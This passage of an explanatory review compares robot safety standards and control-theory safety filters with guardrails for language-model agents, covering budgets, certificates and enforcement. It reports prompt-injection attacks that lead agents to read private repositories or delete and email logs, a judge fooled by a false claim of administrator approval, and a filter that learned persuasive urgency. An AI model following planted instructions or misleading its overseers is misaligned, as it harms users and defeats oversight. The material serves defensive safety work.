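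The multiplier stays at 3 throughout the attack, so it does not explain why the rate rises. Reading eight repositories at that multiplier would use 24 units a minute, and the surcharge for repeated requests roughly doubles this. The budget reduces how many repositories the agent can read, but only the ceiling stops it from publishing them.

### How close the multiplier comes to a speed limit

The multiplier resembles the rule that links a robot's permitted speed to its distance from a person. The table shows how many read permissions the refill of 5 units a minute could sustain indefinitely, ignoring the extra units deducted for repeated requests.

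| Dangerous properties in the session | Multiplier | Cost of each permission to read, per minute | Permissions the refill can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | refused | refused | 0 |

As with a robot, the permitted amount shrinks as the danger gets closer, reaching zero at the boundary. Like a laser scanner, the issuer does not rely on the machine it limits.

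The resemblance is weaker in other respects. A person moving closer to a robot passes through every distance between two metres and one, while the multiplier has only three values before refusal, and a single call can move an agent from one value to the next. Some learned safety filters estimate a continuous margin before failure, but that estimate is also a model's output.

The robot's curve also follows from walking speed, reaction time and braking, so an engineer who chose a different curve would be wrong about where the robot stops. Parkinson and colleagues could have squared their multiplier, giving 2.25 and 9 instead of 1.5 and 3, and no fact would contradict that choice. Administrators set the weights too, and Parkinson and colleagues accept that the absolute values are arbitrary but argue that the order matters more, with writing weighted above reading.

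An agent can also save up its budget. In the attack, a full budget let the agent read eight private repositories at once, although the refill alone could have sustained only one. Standing still all morning does not allow a robot to move too fast beside a person later. The multiplier therefore changes how much of the budget an action uses but does not set a limit, and Parkinson and colleagues say that it adds no guarantee of its own. It is meant to influence what the agent chooses, but nobody has yet tested whether it does. There is plenty of room for improvement, since a study they cite found that 6 of 11 agents chose a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of cases.

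Distance grows again when a person walks away from a robot, but a session keeps its dangerous properties until it ends, even if the agent loses the access that introduced them. This is sensible because the agent can still repeat a secret after losing access to the file. But it also blocks some legitimate work. For example, an agent that has read public issues and private code cannot move any of that code to a public repository, even if the user wants it to, without a special exception or a trusted step that cleans the material first.

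The firm guarantees come from the ceiling and the budget. With the settings in the examples, an agent that starts with a full budget can use at most 900 units in an hour, whatever it does, unless the owner grants more. This limit holds only if every route to a resource goes through the issuer. If a credential is left inside a tool, its use won't be counted against the budget. The ceiling also depends on correct labels. If somebody marks a tool as having no outside connection when it has one, the agent can publish private data through it.

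Parkinson and colleagues point out that even with correct labels, the budget limits exposure but not harm. In the attack, the agent had access to each private repository for 11 to 18 minutes, and a program can copy one in seconds. They recommend that any permission whose misuse can't be undone should either come under the ceiling or need approval every time the agent uses it.

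## Safety filters that predict whether harm can still be avoided

An agent can do harm through a series of calls that each look acceptable, so a limit that judges one call at a time may act too late. Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines, addresses this with a safety filter, which checks whether harm would still be avoidable after a proposed action and replaces or blocks the action if it would not. Engineers developed safety filters for drones, cars and walking robots, and researchers have recently adapted them to language-model agents.

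### A monitor, a fallback and a switching rule

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, divide a safety filter into three parts. The monitor checks whether each action proposed by the machine's main program is safe. The fallback is a second program designed only to keep the machine safe, for example by braking. The intervention rule determines what happens after the monitor's check. In the simplest version, a safe action goes ahead and the fallback replaces an unsafe one. Control barrier functions, like the one Parma and colleagues used on their robot arm, instead adjust the action as little as possible to keep the machine safe.

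The monitor approves an action only if the fallback could still keep the machine safe afterwards. Suppose the machine starts in a state that the fallback can handle. An approved action leads to another such state, and if the monitor rejects the action, the fallback takes over from the current one. The machine is therefore safe after one step, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

This proof holds even if the main program is untested or hostile, provided the filter correctly predicts how the machine and its surroundings respond. Hsu and colleagues stress that such a guarantee covers only a specified kind of failure under specified operating conditions, such as certain terrain and weather.

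The choice of fallback affects how often a robot completes its task. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares a robot that holds still when the filter intervenes with one that retreats. Holding still lowered task success by 28 to 30 percentage points and did not measurably reduce hazards.

### Why checking one step ahead is too late

Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Suppose the drone is flying at 2 metres per second and can only brake, slowing by at most 2.5 metres per second each second. It needs 0.8 metres to stop. When the obstacle is 0.7 metres away, a monitor that looks a tenth of a second ahead predicts that the drone will still be half a metre away and lets it continue, even though it can no longer avoid the crash.

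The same thing can happen in software. Suppose a shopping agent has a $50 budget and a cart of four items costing $35, $30, $25 and $10. It can remove two items before checkout. The table shows the lowest total it can still reach after removing each item first.

| First item removed | Best second removal | Total at checkout | Amount under budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 | $30 | $35 | $15 |
| $30 | $35 | $35 | $15 |
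| $25 | $35 | $40 | $10 |
| $10 | $35 | $55 | −$5 |

Removing the $10 item makes the cart cheaper, so a one-step check would allow it, even though the agent can't meet the budget afterward. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues that many existing guardrails for language models have this weakness, because they assess risk at each step and may detect a bad outcome only once the model has committed to it.

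### Working backwards from failure

To predict further ahead, a filter needs a measure of failure. Engineers define a margin, written ℓ, which is positive while the machine is safe and negative once it has failed. For a car, the margin can be the distance to the nearest obstacle. For the shopping agent, it is the budget minus the cart total.

The filter then calculates a value V for each state s:

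V(s) = max over actions a of min{ ℓ(s′), V(s′) }

Here s′ is the state after action a. For each action, the formula takes the smaller of two numbers: the margin right after the action, and the smallest margin expected later if the machine keeps choosing the safest actions. V is the largest of these results across all actions, so it measures how close the machine will come to failure if it always acts as safely as possible. If V is negative, the machine can no longer avoid failure. When an action has several possible results, the filter can use the average of V over them or, more cautiously, the lowest value.

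In the shopping example, only the total at checkout counts, so V is the last column of the table. It is −5 after the agent removes the $10 item and 15 after it removes the $35 item. A monitor with access to V would reject removing the $10 item, and the fallback would remove the $35 item instead.

A computer can solve a small problem exactly by starting at the last step and working backwards. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state, and Hsu and colleagues put the limit at about six continuous variables. A robot arm with six joints has twelve, an angle and a speed for each joint.

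Many filters avoid calculating V by simulating the proposed action followed by the fallback. They approve the action if the simulation ends somewhere safe. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out that this can be too cautious, because it tests the fallback instead of the original plan. For example, a car may plan to steer around a parked van. If its only fallback is braking, the filter makes it brake while it can still stop behind the van, so it never steers past. A method called gatekeeper reduces the problem by simulating a switch to the fallback at different times. It can let the car follow its plan if the car could brake safely after passing the van.

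### Pandya and colleagues' filter for language-model agents

*Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposed using safety filters for conversations with AI systems. In its example, the filter changes advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl before anyone puts the wrong one in a microwave.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built such a filter and tested it in simulations. They argue that existing guardrails usually respond to danger by refusing to act, which doesn't prevent a crash when a car is already heading for one. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, by trial and error to estimate V for each action. The same model serves as monitor and fallback. If its estimate for a proposed action is negative, the filter rejects the action and chooses one with a higher estimate.

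In the main test, a simulated car has to drive past two round obstacles without leaving the road. The filter reads a written description of the car's position, direction and surroundings, then chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The car moves at constant speed, so it cannot stop. Training took 66 hours on one graphics card.

Pandya and colleagues first let each fallback steer the whole way by itself. Some cars neither reached the goal nor failed, so the rows do not add up to 100%.

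| What steered the car | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback with full knowledge of the simulator's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| One-step fallback trained to copy the row above | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| Pandya and colleagues' fallback | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step fallback trained on a language model's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking, no training for the task | 39.5% | 59.4% |
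| GPT-4o, no training for the task | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The small model read only a description of the state, but it came within eight percentage points of a fallback that knew the state exactly. It also did far better than much larger models with no special training. GPT-5 and GPT-4o are older models, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

The monitor was weaker than the fallback. It rarely intervened needlessly, rejecting only 1% of the actions after which the best possible fallback could have kept the car safe. But it rejected only 56% of the actions after which its own fallback would fail (a true-negative rate of 0.56). It approved the other 44% because it overestimated how well the fallback could recover. The safety proof requires the monitor to reject all such actions, so it doesn't apply here, and Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee.

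### What happened when the monitor looked only one step ahead

Pandya and colleagues then let language models drive, with a filter that intervened only when its monitor detected danger. For comparison, they trained a monitor of the same size to predict whether the next move would cause a failure. They paired this monitor with the one-step fallback that had reached the goal 81.9% of the time when it steered alone.

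This combination did not substantially improve the language models' success rate. The fallback was good, but the monitor triggered it when the car was already too close to an obstacle. The filter trained to predict further ahead had the highest success rate with every language model tested, although it was trained with only the smallest.

The one-step monitor had the lowest failure rate when its response was simply to stop, because the simulation then ended before the crash, whereas a real car would keep moving. A test could similarly make a software guardrail look safer than it is by counting every refusal as safe and ignoring the half-finished task that the agent leaves behind.

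### The shopping and advice tests

In the shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart under $50 by removing at most five items. The filter and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of the eight carts (87.5%), and the filter's base model succeeded with five (62.5%). With so few carts, the difference between the filter and its base model could easily be luck. The filter also needed 150 hours of training that GPT-4o did not need to do as well.

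In the advice test, the filter could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. When the filter gave advice only in danger, the driver reached the goal in 64.2% of runs, up from 44.9% without advice, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. A second simulated driver listened only to advice that seemed urgent. Its success rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, but it still failed in 57.1% of runs.

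The filter intervened in more than 60% of time steps with either driver, which a real person might soon find tiresome. Pandya and colleagues also told the filter which way the car should go, so the test measured only whether it could persuade the driver. With the second driver, it learned to stress the danger and put its advice in capital letters. A filter that learns to sound urgent would also be more persuasive when its advice is wrong.

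### The need for a simulator and a margin

This kind of filter learns from failures, so it needs a simulator where failures do no real harm and a measure of how close each state is to failure. That measure is obvious for cars and budgets but not for leaked secrets or damaging emails.

A model could judge failures instead, but *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) found that current models are not reliable enough. The paper tested models that process both images and text on robot scenes. The best one, from Google's Gemini family, correctly recognised 95.2% of the scenes without a failure but only 56.4% of the failures. Another model recognised every scene without a failure but only 1.6% of the failures. A filter trained on these labels would treat many failures as safe.

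A program can run an agent on a copy of its files, which might make software seem easy to simulate. Some filters also use a simulator during operation to try several actions from the same starting point. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* examines one such filter for robots.

This 2026 paper reports that the filter has to return the simulator to exactly the same state before each trial, and that this reset did not work on two robot benchmarks. An agent's files are easy to restore, but a program cannot restore a customer's inbox or simulate how the customer will reply.

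### Baheri and Wei's filter built from logs

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) calculated a filter from an agent's ordinary logs, without needing a simulator or a trained model. They tested it in a small file system with a protected production directory.

Engineers first choose a few yes-or-no facts to represent the situation. For the file system, they use four: whether the agent is in the protected directory, whether it can write, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has already issued a destructive command. These make 16 possible states. The agent has six possible actions (read, change permissions, write, delete, send or halt), so there are 96 state-action pairs. Engineers also list the states that could follow each pair and mark which states are harmful.

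The logs show how often each outcome followed each pair. These frequencies are only estimates, so the filter considers every set of probabilities within a certain distance of them:

β = √( (2/n) × ln( (2ᵏ − 2) × R / δ ) )

In this formula, n is the number of observations, k is the number of possible outcomes, R is the number of pairs, and δ is the accepted chance that any of the estimates falls outside its range. The distance β is the sum of the differences between the estimated and true probabilities. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, and each occurred in half of 4,000 observations. With 96 pairs and a δ of 5%, β is about 0.064, so the true probability of each outcome could be from 46.8% to 53.2%.

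An agent's earlier results influence what it does next, so the number of observations for each pair is partly random. Baheri and Wei therefore fix n before looking at the logs and use exactly the first n observations for each pair. If a pair has fewer, the filter assumes that any listed outcome could follow with any probability.

### The worst-case calculation

The filter next calculates W, the highest possible probability of harm within the next k calls:

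Wₖ(s) = max over permitted actions a, and over probabilities p in the range for (s, a), of Σ p(s′) × Wₖ₋₁(s′)

W is 1 in a harmful state and 0 once the agent has halted. With no calls left, it is 0 in every other state. The sum runs over the listed outcomes s′, and the formula assumes the most dangerous permitted action and the least favourable probabilities. V, by contrast, assumes that the machine acts as safely as it can.

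Suppose an agent gives itself, without confirmation, permission to write in the production directory. The logs come from a careful agent that never did this, so the filter must treat every listed outcome as possible, including one after which the next write does harm, and W is therefore 1. The filter forbids actions until W at the start of the task is within a chosen budget, which is 5% for the file system. It keeps the task possible where it can, but permits only halting if no other restriction brings W within the budget.

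The result is a certificate, with 95% confidence, that no agent behind the filter will cause one of the specified harms with a probability above the calculated limit. A company can replace the language model without recalculating anything, because W is already calculated for the worst possible choice of permitted actions. The certificate also covers prompt injection, even when the attack isn't detected, because that worst case includes any permitted actions a deceived agent might choose.

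Baheri and Wei checked the calculation on a grid of 49 squares, where they knew the true probabilities. With 12,000 logged runs and a budget of 10%, one filter had a certified risk of at most 7.2%, while the true worst case was 0.9%. The true risk stayed below the certified one in all 100 repetitions with new logs. However, the safety margin made the filter more restrictive. It forbade 50.5% of the pairs, and would have forbidden only 25.5% if it could have used all the observations.

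### Results in the file system

The table compares four filters, all built from the same 4,000 logged runs. The last column shows whether an agent trying to do harm succeeded.

| Filter | Share of pairs forbidden | Harm by a hostile agent |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid any pair seen fewer than 10 times | 80.2% | Never |
| Bayesian estimate of the probabilities | 8.3% | Never |
| Baheri and Wei | 4.2% | Never |
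| Treat the logged frequencies as exact | 0% | Always |

The last filter failed because the harmful routes did not appear in the logs, so it gave them a probability of zero. Baheri and Wei's filter forbade 4 of the 96 pairs, while the simple counting rule forbade about 77. The additional restrictions did not hinder a competent agent, which succeeded 99% of the time with every filter. The extra freedom that Baheri and Wei's filter allows matters only to agents that work differently from the one in the logs.

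The certified risk in the file system was 0.00. This suggests that the four prohibitions blocked every listed route to harm, in which case the estimated probabilities hardly mattered. Someone who knew the routes could probably have written the same four rules by hand. The method is still useful for finding such rules when there are too many combinations for a person to check.

Baheri and Wei then tested the filter on seven agents: a scripted one and three sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model at two settings each. Each agent did 150 runs, 39 of which included a planted instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, the agents' rates of harm ranged from 0% to 84.7%. With it, no agent did harm in any of the 1,050 runs. By the usual statistical reasoning, the average rate with the filter is probably below 0.29%.

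The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, followed the planted instruction in 31 of its 39 attacked runs at the more predictable setting. The filter blocked the deletion every time, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3%. The 3-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. It tended to give itself write permission before getting confirmation, and after the filter blocked this, it went back for the confirmation. At the more predictable setting, the smallest model kept trying the forbidden action, which the filter blocked, and never completed the task.

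### What the certificate assumes

The certificate depends on four assumptions, all of which the file system satisfies by design. The facts must include everything that affects what happens next. The list of outcomes for each action must be complete. Halting must always be safe, which it would not be for Pandya and colleagues' car. The environment must respond the same way no matter which agent is acting.

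A file system meets the last condition because it carries out a deletion in the same way no matter who requests it. People may respond differently to different models. If a manager has to confirm a change, a more persuasive new model may get confirmation more often, and the logged frequencies would be wrong for that model. Pandya and colleagues' advice test shows how a model can learn to change a listener's response.

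The agent may react to the filter, but the certificate allows for this because Baheri and Wei's calculation includes every sequence of permitted actions, whatever makes the agent choose it. Such reactions make ordinary test results hard to interpret. When Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, ran the same tasks with and without a filter, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. Blocking one action had sometimes led the agent to another harmful one.

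### How a missing fact voids the guarantee

Suppose writing in the production directory is harmless with confirmation and always harmful without it, but the engineers forget to include confirmation among the facts. The careful agent in the logs writes only after obtaining confirmation, so none of the 4,000 logged writes did harm. Because the filter cannot distinguish confirmed writes from unconfirmed ones, it would put the risk of any write, even an unconfirmed one, at about 3% at most. More logs of the same kind would lower the estimate further.

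Baheri and Wei propose a test for missing facts. If the facts are complete, the state before the current one should not help predict what happens next. When they removed the confirmation fact, the test detected a problem in 4 of the 7 pairs with enough data. With all four facts included, it found no problems, but only 15 of the 96 pairs had enough data to test. They acknowledge that the test can show that a set of facts is inadequate but cannot confirm that one is adequate.

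They also calculate how much a small omission could raise the risk. If unrecorded history can shift the outcome probabilities by η, measured in the same way as β, the certified risk over T calls rises by at most T × η / 2. Over 10 calls, η must be at most 0.01 to keep this increase within the 5% budget. In the file-system test, chance alone could produce an apparent η of up to 0.20, so the test could easily miss an omission that exceeds this limit.

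None of the file system's four facts records whether the agent has read something confidential. The filter would therefore let a deceived agent read a private file and email it to a stranger, and the certificate would still be valid, because the engineers did not define that as harm.

### Facts that a program can check

Ray works out which rules such a filter can enforce. The filter must be able to recognise when an action would break the rule. A daily limit on transfers and a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked access both meet this condition. A rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation does not, because the filter cannot take back a payment or force a later confirmation, and blocking the payment would also stop agents that were going to confirm it.

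Other rules depend on facts that a program cannot establish with certainty, such as whether an email contains personal information. A model can judge this, but an attacker can influence its judgment. When Ray added one short sentence claiming that an administrator had approved the action, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

A strict judge also interferes with the agent's tasks. One of Ray's filters reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. If a certificate relies on such a judge for its facts, each misjudgement makes the filter's record of the agent's state wrong, and the calculated limit may no longer hold.

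### From 96 pairs to the open web

*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) defines an open environment as one that designers cannot practically specify in full. The web is an open environment because a visited page can contain anything, a form can trigger a purchase or a message, and sites change after the logs were made. Nobody can list every outcome, and leaving one out can invalidate the certificate.

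The filter also needs an unmanageable amount of data. Each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. With 20 facts and six actions, there are 6.3 million state-action pairs, and observing each one 4,000 times would require 25 billion logged calls. Many of these pairs would never occur. But if harm could follow an action, the filter may have to block it whenever there are too few observations of it, so an agent on the web would face frequent refusals.

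Robots that take instructions from language models have an easier version of this problem. Du and Chan (2026) describe the usual arrangement in *Large Language Models in the Loop*. The language model sets goals every few seconds or minutes, a conventional controller handles the movement, and filters check the model's output. Even with this arrangement, Du and Chan call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

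Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, also build their filter from logged data, in this case recorded movements. The filter calculates everywhere a robot could end up under the language model's plan. If that area touches an obstacle, the filter changes the plan or uses a safe manoeuvre. They assume that the robot can always brake and stay still, that obstacles don't move, and that the robot senses all of them.

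Robot safety filters also assume that similar movements have similar results, which lets them fill the gaps between measurements. A robot that turns one degree further, for example, ends up in nearly the same place. Similar commands can have very different results. A one-character change in a file path can make a deletion command remove a whole directory instead of a temporary file, so Baheri and Wei need separate observations for each pair.

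A filter could handle the web by tracking facts that do not depend on what a page contains. Two properties from Meta's Rule of Two would qualify, exposure to untrustworthy text and access to private data. Opening any outside page always makes the first one true, so the filter needs no logs to predict the outcome. It could then enforce the same kind of ceiling as Parkinson and colleagues' issuer, even against pages that nobody anticipated. But it would also block the same kind of legitimate work, and the rule would not relax however much good behaviour was logged.

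## What the robot safety standards demand of the part that enforces the limit

A speed limit protects people only while the part that enforces it works. If a scanner stops detecting people or a relay sticks, the arm keeps moving faster than the limit set by the separation formula. The robot standards therefore set requirements for the enforcing parts as well as for the limits. Most of these requirements have a counterpart for the program that checks an agent's tool calls.

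### How the standards fit together

The main robot standard, ISO 10218, has two parts. Part 1 covers the robot as its manufacturer sells it. CSA Group's *Industrial robots, robot applications, and robot cells* (2026), the Canadian edition, treats that robot as partly completed machinery, because it cannot do a job until somebody adds a tool and a program. Part 2 covers the finished installation. Nelson Shea (2025) explains its two main terms in *Warning! Explicit Content*. A robot application includes the tool on the end of the arm, the intended use, the program and the workpiece. A robot cell is an application with safeguards, which can be a fence, a scanner or the robot's own safety functions.

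The 2025 revision moved most of ISO/TS 15066 into Part 2, but ISO's catalogue still lists the older specification as published and due for revision, to be replaced by ISO/AWI 15066-1. The replacement project began in June 2025 and covers thresholds and data for physical contact, according to *Collaborative Safety*, an entry from the German standards body DIN. The contact limits may therefore change again, but until then a company building a new cell should take them from Part 2.

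Several countries have adopted the revision. The American edition, R15.06-2025, appeared in October 2025 with a third part for companies that use robot cells, according to ANSI, the US standards institute. Canada followed in 2026 with some national changes. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the European Commission listed both parts of the revision as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. But the listing is under the Machinery Directive, which a new Machinery Regulation replaces on 20 January 2027.

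### Why the same arm can be acceptable for one job only

CSA Group uses boxes of paper tissues and hot metal bolts to illustrate how similar robot applications can differ in risk. If a light arm hands a worker the tissues, a bump from the arm or the box would do no harm, but a gentle touch from a hot bolt can burn someone even though the arm is no faster or stronger. The arm's manufacturer doesn't know what a customer will put in the gripper, so nobody can validate the arm by itself as safe to work beside.

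The layout of the workspace also affects how a robot can be safeguarded. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* (Walter, Bexten and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways for a robot to fasten collars on an aircraft fuselage. A large robot behind a fence is simple to safeguard, but moving the fuselage in and out is cumbersome. With a smaller robot in a fixed position, engineers can calculate the largest space the arm might sweep through while stopping, and place light curtains around that space in advance.

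An autonomous mobile robot chooses its own positions along the fuselage, so engineers can't place the curtains beforehand. The safety system has to calculate the space while the robot works, or check that each new movement stays within limits that engineers have already assessed. The robot does the same job in all three versions, but the mobile version needs a much more complicated safety system.

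According to Nelson Shea, the duties in Part 2 apply to any company that does the integration. A factory that buys an arm and assembles its own cell therefore has to meet them, even if its managers think of it as a customer.

### From a hazard to a required reliability

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the new Machinery Regulation, sets out the steps of a risk assessment:

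1. Determine the machine's limits, including its intended use and any misuse that people could reasonably foresee.
2. Identify the hazards and the situations in which they could injure someone.
3. Estimate each risk from the severity and probability of the injury.
4. Decide whether the risk needs reducing.
5. Remove the hazard by design if possible. Otherwise minimise it, add protective measures for what is left, and tell users about any remaining risk.

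The best solution for the hot bolts is to let them cool before the robot picks them up. If the process needs them hot, a scanner can keep people away. Gloves and a warning come last because they depend on the worker.

A scanner that stops the robot is part of a safety function, so the engineer has to decide how reliable it must be. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, defines five performance levels by the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to work when someone needs it. The last column converts the worst permitted rate into an average time between dangerous failures for a machine that runs continuously.

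| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Time between failures at the worst permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

Level d, the usual level in robot cells, still permits some failures across an industry. If 1,000 cells each run 6,000 hours a year at the highest failure rate level d allows, about six will lose a given safety function each year. The loss can injure someone only if they come too close before anyone notices the fault.

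ISO 13849-1 bases the required performance level on whether the injury could be serious, whether people are often exposed to the hazard, and whether they could usually avoid the harm. When a serious injury is possible and people are often exposed, the standard requires level d if they could usually avoid the harm and level e if they couldn't.

The 2011 robot standards required level d for almost all safety functions. The new standards give each function a default level, which a designer can depart from after a more thorough risk assessment. IBF Solutions lists level d for the protective stop and for the function that keeps a robot at a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s. The emergency stop needs only level c, which makes sense because the Machinery Regulation treats it as a backup to other safeguards.

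Part 1 also divides industrial robots into two classes. Class I covers robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, and Class II covers all others. Safety functions on Class I robots usually need only level b. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes that the standard includes a test of the maximum force a Class I robot can exert. The application still needs its own assessment, because even a very weak arm can hold something dangerous, such as a hot bolt.

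### Why two channels help, and what limits them

Engineers often reach level d by duplicating the enforcing parts. Suppose one channel, made up of a sensor, its logic and a relay, fails dangerously at a rate λ of 10⁻⁵ per hour. By itself it reaches only level a. With two such channels, either of which can stop the robot, and a test every T hours that finds any fault, the combined failure rate is about:

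λ²T + βλ

The first term is the rate at which both channels fail independently between tests. With a test every 24 hours, it is 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is better than level e requires. The second term covers faults that disable both channels at once through a shared cause, such as an overheated cabinet, and β is the share of faults that do this. If β is 2%, the second term is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than 80 times the first. The pair therefore reaches level d, and improving it further depends almost entirely on removing shared causes.

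### Validation and reassessment

Validation means checking that the finished safety function does what the risk assessment required. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to design machines so that users can test the safety functions where applicable. The checks have to cover the cell's worst-case behavior. Walter and colleagues, for example, calculate the space an arm might need for every combination of braking distances in its joints. Their calculation includes emergency braking that pulls the arm off its planned path.

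A substantial modification can reopen a machine's assessment. Under the Machinery Regulation, a modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs either a new guard or sensor that requires changes to the existing safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. The definition includes digital changes, so new software can qualify, as can a new gripper.

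### Attackers and safety functions that learn

A correct safety function gives no protection if somebody can quietly change its settings. The new ISO 10218 therefore covers cybersecurity where it affects robot safety. The Machinery Regulation is more specific, requiring manufacturers to identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them from accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine has to record evidence of any intervention in its software. Its controls must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties.

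From 20 January 2027, the regulation also restricts machines that learn. The manufacturer sets the limits of each safety function during the risk assessment. The machine may not change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must stay within its defined task and movement space. It must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year.

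An outside body must always assess a self-evolving safety component that uses machine learning. But the regulation's definitions do not include self-evolving behaviour, so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory. The same uncertainty would apply to the network that Kim and colleagues trained to slow their soldering robot if a company sold it as a safety component.

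Since July 2026, under an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act no longer apply directly to machinery. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including rules on data governance, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements will apply only to AI that affects safety. According to a UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), they will not cover AI that only improves performance or convenience, and will probably apply to few current machines.

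Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that the delay leaves workers' protection uncertain. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. EUROGIP points out that the regulation's existing safety requirements apply in the meantime. If the braking system counts as self-evolving, those requirements include keeping a record of its decisions. However, the record is only for a national authority to check compliance, so this rule would still give the forklift driver no right to see it.

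### An enforcer that every action has to pass through

A robot's safety controller can cut power to every motor, so it can stop the arm however the planning program fails. The equivalent for an agent is an enforcer outside the language model that every action has to pass through. Computer security experts have long called this principle complete mediation, which means checking every protected operation.

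Complete mediation is harder to achieve for an agent because its actions don't all depend on one thing like a power supply. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (November 2026), Zhou and Zhang point out that one action may have effects through several tools, other agents and outside services. For example, a program that checks tool calls may receive only a request to run a script, while the script uploads a file. An enforcer that also controls network traffic could stop the upload.

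Even a check that examines the right operation can examine the wrong object. An agent may get approval to overwrite a harmless file, but the file's name may point to something else by the time the command runs. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that identifies the actual object before deciding whether to allow the operation, then confirms during the operation that the command has reached that object.

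The table gives five of the mechanisms they survey. Each one works only if something else is also right.

| Mechanism | What it controls | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Rules derived from the task, as in Conseca | Which actions suit the request | Trustworthy information about the task |
| Narrow credentials | What a service will accept from the agent | A well-chosen scope, and services that verify it |
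| Checks on tool calls, as in Progent | Each call and its details | Knowing what each tool does, and who may widen the rules |
| Confinement of running programs | Web requests, processes and objects such as files | Every route passing through the enforcer |
| Labels that follow data | Where private data may go | Correct labels and rules for releasing data |

These assumptions resemble those behind a light curtain, which protects people only if they cannot walk around it. A safety engineer can inspect a robot cell for gaps in the fence, but for an agent, someone has to list every credential, connector and network route it can use.

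### Limits that disappear between components

Components that each work correctly can still fail to enforce what the user approved. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The written policy names the summary and the recipient, but the system issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service verifies the credential correctly and would also deliver a message to Bob.

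Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a condition:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the credentials and checks that implement it. E is every effect those controls would let through, α maps those effects to the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy allows. The controls may be stricter than the policy but never looser. The message to Bob breaks this condition even if no agent ever sends it.

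This is a useful model for validation. A test of an agent's behaviour shows only what it did with its permissions, whereas this condition also covers permissions it left unused. A robot engineer similarly tests a stop at full speed and full load, even if the robot normally runs at half speed. A computer can check the condition if people write the policy and each tool's effects in a restricted logical language. The description of those effects must be complete, and the agent must have no unchecked way to act. Few tools come with such a description today.

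The condition also has to hold for a group of agents. If a user allows one purchase and the agent delegates it to two others, each allowed to buy one item, they can buy two between them. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires the safety controls of connected machines to apply coherently to the whole assembly. Zhou and Zhang's remedy resembles Mohammadi's shared budget. The system checks the remaining quantity and reserves it in one indivisible step, so two agents cannot both claim the last item.

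### Assessing each deployment and each change

The risk of a language model, like that of a robot arm without a gripper, depends on what somebody connects to it. The same model could summarise public bug reports with a read-only token or manage a company's payments. Testing the model alone can't show that both uses are acceptable, just as a robot's datasheet can't show whether the robot may hand someone a hot bolt. By the logic of Part 2, the company that connects the model to its tools is the integrator and should assess the risk.

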